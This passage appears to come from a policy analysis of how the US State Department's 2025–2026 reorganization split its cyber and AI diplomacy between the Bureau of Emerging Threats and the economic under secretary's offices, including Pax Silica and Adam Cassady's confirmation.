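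The bureau has five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. The May 2025 plan would instead have combined three security offices from CDP, the cyber bureau, with one from the arms control bureau. In the notice of that plan, the department listed the new bureau's subjects as autonomous weapons, AI, the militarization of space and engineered bioweapons, but not cyberattacks. The bureau was labeled the Bureau of *Emerging Technology* in one of the notice's charts. By the launch, the department's description listed cyberspace first, and biological weapons had no office of their own.

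Anny Vu, a career diplomat who had recently been the top official at the US embassy in Beijing, leads the Bureau of Emerging Threats. Her experience with China is relevant to the bureau's work. Her title is senior bureau official, although the organization chart called for an assistant secretary. JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* named two other leaders, Jan Piechowski and Mary Bischoping, whose previous posts were not in technology but in public diplomacy for the Western Hemisphere and in policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan. The bureau reports to Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control.

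According to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, the department did not disclose the bureau's budget or staffing, or explain how the bureau would work with agencies that already handle cybersecurity, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency. Without budget and staffing figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the bureau added capacity or mainly gave transferred staff a new name and superior.

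Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that placing the bureau in the arms control group was "the right instinct," because it put cyber, AI and space into the same strategic discussions as conventional and nuclear weapons. But he doubted that diplomats could keep up with conflicts in which AI has cut the time for some military decisions from days to minutes. He also thought the bureau's name was out of date because the threats were already in use. A person familiar with CDP had made the same complaint the previous summer, telling Cybersecurity Dive that cybersecurity was "extant" rather than emerging.

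David Small, a board member at the security company Xcape, expected the bureau to produce sanctions and treaties more than technical help, and advised companies to keep relying on CISA. This division of labor is reasonable, since sanctions and treaties are what a foreign ministry can offer. The overlap with CDP is a more serious problem. A former cyber diplomat warned that the new bureau could conflict with the existing structure, according to the headline of Inside Cybersecurity's *State Dept.’s new Bureau of Emerging Threats may conflict with existing structure* (2026).

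### A new cyber ambassador

CDP, the other half of the old bureau, still had no permanent leader. In March 2026, Trump nominated Adam Cassady to lead it. Cassady was deputy head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency. According to MeriTalk, he had previously worked for more than four years at the Federal Communications Commission, where he was chief of staff to a commissioner. His background suited the telecommunications and digital economy work that remained in CDP.

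In *Statement of Adam Cassady*, delivered on April 16, Cassady (2026) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that "economic security is national security" and compared undersea cables, data centers and satellites to the sea lanes and energy routes of earlier eras. He described CDP's role as securing supply chains, promoting trusted technology, defending an open internet and shaping international standards. He also criticized rules that force companies to store data inside a country. He did not mention responding to cyberattacks, negotiating norms for state behavior online or the Bureau of Emerging Threats in the statement.

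The senators did little to clarify his authority. Matishak reports in *Trump's cyber ambassador nominee advances to full Senate vote* that they asked him one question, about the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and he said he did not yet have a strong view. The committee approved him 17–5, with five Democrats opposed. Its senior Democrat, Jeanne Shaheen, voted for him but wanted him to develop a firm position on the chips.

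On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Cassady by 51–47 in a package of more than 70 nominees, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of him or the reorganization. His confirmation filled a post that the law requires and that had been vacant for more than 18 months. Arielle Roth, the head of NTIA, said his experience made him exceptionally well suited to the job.

The uncertainty was more about the job than about Cassady himself. Matishak, in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear how much influence he would have, and Nextgov/FCW's *Senate confirms Adam Cassady to run State Department cyberspace bureau* (2026) described his responsibilities as "not entirely clear" under the new structure. Cassady has the legal lead on cyber diplomacy, and his position requires Senate confirmation, while Vu's does not. But the specialists in cyberattacks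 and state behavior work for Vu and DiNanno, so Cassady can call on them only if those officials cooperate or someone above them insists. If a foreign minister wanted to discuss a Chinese intrusion, both bureaus could plausibly claim the meeting.

### The bills in Congress

The House began writing the new bureau into law before the bureau opened. On September 10, Keith Self, who had chaired the April 2025 hearing on CDP, introduced *H.R. 5247* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would require the secretary to maintain a Bureau of Emerging Threats, led by an assistant secretary who reports to a renamed under secretary for international security affairs. The department created the bureau on its own authority, so without such a law a later secretary could reorganize it again. The bill authorizes "the funds necessary" for fiscal 2026 and 2027 but sets no amount.

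The bureau described in the bill differs from the one the department opened. Under the bill, the assistant secretary would advise on autonomous weapons, engineered bioweapons and new uses of AI, biotechnology and quantum technology, and would lead diplomacy on security in space, under the sea and in the polar regions. Those duties do not include cybersecurity. The only cyber function listed for the bureau is the "military application of cyberspace operations," though the under secretary could assign other work. The department gave the bureau it opened an Office of Cybersecurity and another office for critical infrastructure.

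H.R. 5247 does not mention CDP or amend its statutory duties, so it would leave Cassady responsible for work that Vu's staff does. The bill deals only with the security side of the department, so the omission is not evidence that House members wanted to abandon CDP. According to CyberScoop's summer 2025 opinion article, Self's subcommittee staff were drafting provisions to strengthen the bureau's mandate. But when the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) approved a package of nine State Department bills on September 18, its summary listed Emerging Threats and a new bureau for commercial diplomacy and did not mention CDP.

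The committee sent the package toward a vote in the full House. Any of the nine bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both houses in the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Democrats will also take over the committees that oversee the department. The new chairmen will be able to demand details the department did not disclose at the launch, including the new bureau's staffing and budget.

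## What the changes did to AI diplomacy

When the department split CDP, it also split its work on AI. The economic under secretary now handles exports, supply chains and digital rules, while the arms control under secretary handles hostile uses of AI. It is much less clear who, if anyone, is responsible for AI as a whole.

### The present division of work

The department's most prominent official on AI is Jacob Helberg, who became economic under secretary in October 2025. He had worked at Google, advised the software company Palantir and written a book about technology and the struggle for global power, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the transcript of an event with him. Three other parts of the department work on AI.

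| Office | AI work |
|---|---|
| Economic under secretary (Helberg) | Exports of American AI, supply chains for chips and minerals, partnerships with other governments |
| CDP (Adam Cassady, under Helberg) | Internet governance, technical standards, networks and digital economy policy |
| Office of Disruptive Technology, in the Bureau of Emerging Threats (Anny Vu, under Thomas DiNanno) | Misuse of AI and quantum technology by adversaries |
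| Bureau of International Organization Affairs | American positions on AI at the UN and other multilateral bodies |

The entry for the Office of Disruptive Technology is partly inferred from its name, because the department has published little about what each office in the Bureau of Emerging Threats does. A department spokesperson told ABC News that the bureau would deal with "the misuse of disruptive technology like AI and quantum."

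Putting CDP under Helberg lets him offer a government both mobile networks and data centers, using staff who all report to him. He argued at the Hudson Institute that the United States has to compete for both, because most of the world's internet users reach AI systems through mobile connections.

The State Department said on S/TECH's old web page that the office led planning for "integrated international technology diplomacy." The May 2025 plan gave this coordinating work to a new deputy assistant secretary in CDP. No public record appears to show that anyone holds that post, or that another office took over the work. The department may have assigned the work without announcing it.

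Even if someone holds the post, its rank is a problem. The new official would work for Cassady, who works for Helberg, and would have to persuade staff who answer to DiNanno. S/TECH could not give orders to other bureaus either, but it belonged to the secretary's office and did not work for an economic or arms control official. Helberg seems to coordinate work on exports and supply chains himself.

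### The policy behind the work

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, devoted one of its three parts to diplomacy and security. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reports that the plan supported cooperation among like-minded countries but complained that many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies influence standards for surveillance. The plan also called for selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from rivals.

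Trump signed an executive order for the American AI Exports Program on the day the plan came out. The Commerce Department runs the program and invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centers, models and applications for foreign buyers. The State Department lines up diplomatic and financial support. The secretary of state chairs the interagency group that coordinates federal financing for the packages, and is responsible for a single government strategy to promote AI exports. Rubio therefore has a clear mandate to coordinate AI diplomacy, but only on exports.

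Two months earlier, the administration had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the later offer of American technology to trusted partners a complete reversal of that approach. At the Hudson Institute, Helberg acknowledged that exporting technology wins market share but also puts the technology in more hands, and that some of it may leak to countries the United States distrusts. He said the department wanted "everyone on the American stack" and was looking for technical safeguards against leakage.

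The administration is much less interested in common rules for AI. In June 2026 Helberg told an Atlantic Council audience that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance." He left room for cooperation on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said officials were discussing this with other countries, but the administration had not decided what to do.

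Helberg was describing work that mostly belongs to DiNanno's Bureau of Emerging Threats. He has been publicly discussing coordination with allies on these harms, but he will need specialists from DiNanno's group if the administration decides to pursue it. Helberg's list also left out accidents and loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm without a hostile user.

In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the government would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and an official in the international organizations bureau told staff that day to change their documents and positions, according to Lee (2026) in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. In October a cable extended the wording to all the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records,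 according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

The new term could cause confusion abroad, because AI companies usually use it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December. According to the Washington Examiner, Trump also announced a White House task force in October, the "Super Intelligence Force," led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton.

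### Pax Silica

Helberg's main project is Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. He launched it on December 12, 2025, with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The State Department called it American AI diplomacy "at its best," according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

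The group grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and by August it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the technology policy think tank ITIF. A separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement, which supports wider access to AI and its infrastructure, had 35 signatories. Paraguay became the 26th signatory of the main declaration on October 23. It agreed to explore using its minerals and hydroelectric power for what the department called "super intelligence infrastructure," but ProKerala's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) noted that the announcement identified no data center, company or investment.

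Countries that sign the *Pax Silica Declaration* take on few specific obligations. They declare a shared vision, encourage joint projects and say they intend to cooperate against unfair trade practices. They "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but do not promise to sell anyone chips. They also want to build trusted networks, including fiber-optic cables and data centers, and to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control." The text briefly mentions trustworthy systems but has nothing on testing AI models, reporting accidents or limiting military use.

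Helberg described the commitments as somewhat stricter in practice. He said signatories would have to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that the United States would not later learn that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. He also said partners had to adopt "pretty strict standards" and specific safeguards, but he did not list them. Joint projects would begin as pilots among a few countries because members have different capabilities.

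On November 15, 2026, the seven founders, the two Gulf states and India followed up with the San Francisco Declaration. They proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reported that the declaration imposed no immediate trade restrictions. The occasion was a retreat for founders, so the absence of the other 16 signatories does not show that they objected.

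Funding for these efforts is uncertain. In March the department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that examined the public records, could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for an AI system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, and closed applications eight days after the announcement. It described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing showed estimated funding of $0, which may be a clerical matter. By mid-November the site had found no record of an award, though one may exist.

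Pax Silica has also met opposition. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested in November against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. In Europe, the administration's dislike of AI regulation has hindered its supply chain agenda. Helberg said the European Union agreed with him that supply chains need to be secure, but that disagreement over AI and software rules was the biggest obstacle to working together.

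Pax Silica is good evidence that the department can still start an AI initiative and persuade other governments to join. It is weaker evidence of results, since those governments have so far agreed mostly to keep talking. It also tests only some of the department's abilities, because negotiating over minerals, ports and investment takes different knowledge from judging whether an AI model is dangerous.

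### Evidence of lost expertise

The department has not published how many AI specialists it had before and after July 2025, so outsiders cannot measure the lost expertise. The best available figures are the counts of dismissals from S/TECH and CDP that Cybersecurity Dive got from people familiar with the cuts. S/TECH was so small that losing all its civil servants was serious, but the number dismissed is a poor measure of what they knew.

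Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said the department had lost experts in cyber policy, 5G, quantum computing and other emerging technologies, and called the effect "significant," according to India Weekly. India Weekly also reported that half of CDP's telecommunications policy team lost their jobs. This is probably an inaccurate account of the cuts to the regional team, since half of the entire telecommunications division would be more people than were reported laid off across all of CDP.

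*Tech Diplomacy, Interrupted*, an essay on the Substack newsletter notsoforeignpolicy, describes the loss of training in more detail. It was written by a former department employee who managed foreign aid programs in another bureau, and it includes an interview with Brian Street, CDP's deputy director for communications and congressional relations until the department dismissed him. Starting in 2022, diplomats could take a course on cyberspace and digital policy at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's training school. Eric Geller, a reporter who attended a session for *Wired* in February 2024, found that diplomats liked the course and that those who had taken it sent Washington more reports on their host countries' technology plans. That increase is the closest thing to a measured benefit, but the essay gives no figures and does not specify whether the course has ended.

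CDP also arranged for department employees to study technology diplomacy at universities, think tanks and other outside organizations. The author had a place on a year-long fellowship due to start in August 2025, and would have had to work for the department for at least three years afterward. Expecting layoffs, the author gave up the place and resigned in June. The department closed the author's office the next month. One first-hand account cannot establish how many others made the same choice, but a count of layoffs would miss this loss because the author left before they began.

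The essay overstates its case in places. The author writes that the department "dismantled" CDP, which still exists in reduced form. The author also writes that the department stands to lose nearly all its capacity for technology diplomacy, a prediction that is hard to reconcile with Pax Silica's growth. The narrower claim, that the department stopped developing people who understand the technology, is more plausible, and the department has published nothing that would refute it.

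### Structure, staffing and policy

Some of the changes in the department's AI diplomacy would have happened without the reorganization, though critics often attribute all of them to it.

The administration's opposition to global AI rules comes from its policy, not from the reorganization. If Rubio had left S/TECH and CDP unchanged, their diplomats would still have been told to argue against international governance of AI, and safety agreements like those the Biden administration pursued would still have lost American support. The choice of suppliers is also policy. Street said that CDP had been happy to help countries buy equipment from Nokia or Ericsson, both European companies, as long as they did not buy Chinese equipment. Helberg's priority is to sell American systems. The January 2025 suspension of foreign aid, which according to the essay stopped much of CDP's work overnight, came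 three months before Rubio announced his plan.

The department lost specialists through the staff cuts. It could have moved CDP and closed S/TECH while keeping their people, or dismissed the same people without moving any office. This loss will probably take the longest to repair. A new president can change AI policy in a day, and a secretary can move CDP back after 15 days' notice to Congress, but the fellowship alone took a year and was meant to produce benefits over the following three years.

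The main structural concern is that AI is divided between two under secretaries, apparently with no one below the deputy secretary to connect their work. Rehiring every specialist would not fix this. However, the evidence of harm is weaker for this division than for the other changes. Painter and others predicted turf battles in July 2025, eight months before the Bureau of Emerging Threats opened, so their warnings are not evidence that any battle over AI took place. The reorganization may even have helped exports by putting Helberg in charge of both the sales effort and the bureau for networks and standards.

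### An illustration: a country that wants chips and safety tests

Suppose a country that has signed the Pax Silica Declaration wants 50,000 advanced American chips for a national data center. Its government also worries that AI agents running there might act outside their instructions and damage hospital or banking systems. It asks the United States to share safety test results and help set up an incident reporting system.

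The request for chips would go to Helberg's staff, who could discuss financing, energy and the safeguards they expect against smuggling or Chinese access. The Commerce Department would decide on the export license, and the State Department would be among the agencies reviewing the application. Signing the declaration would not guarantee approval. CDP would advise on the cables and mobile networks connecting the data center to its users, and might object if the country planned to require companies to store all their data within its borders. Up to this point the country would deal mostly with one under secretary's group, and the new structure would probably serve it at least as well as the old one.

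The safety request concerns damage that the agents might cause without any adversary, and the department has not publicly assigned that problem to any of its offices. If the country instead feared that Iranian hackers would use the agents to attack its hospitals, it could go to the Bureau of Emerging Threats. The test results might exist elsewhere in the government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit models voluntarily before release, so that officials could review them for cybersecurity and national security risks. Someone at the State Department would have to know about those reviews, ask for the results and get permission to share them.

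Before 2025, the country's embassy could have called S/TECH. S/TECH could not have released the results either, and its overlap with CDP might have caused some delay. But its job was to find the right officials and bring them together. Now Helberg's staff would have to do that while also handling the sale, and they have a reason to keep safety questions from slowing the deal. DiNanno's staff might instead want to hold back the chips until the country had better defenses against theft. If the two under secretaries could not agree, the deputy secretary would have to decide.

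The country might then propose running the incident reporting system through the UN so that its neighbors could join. The request would go to the Bureau of International Organization Affairs, and under current policy the department would probably refuse, regardless of how its offices were organized.
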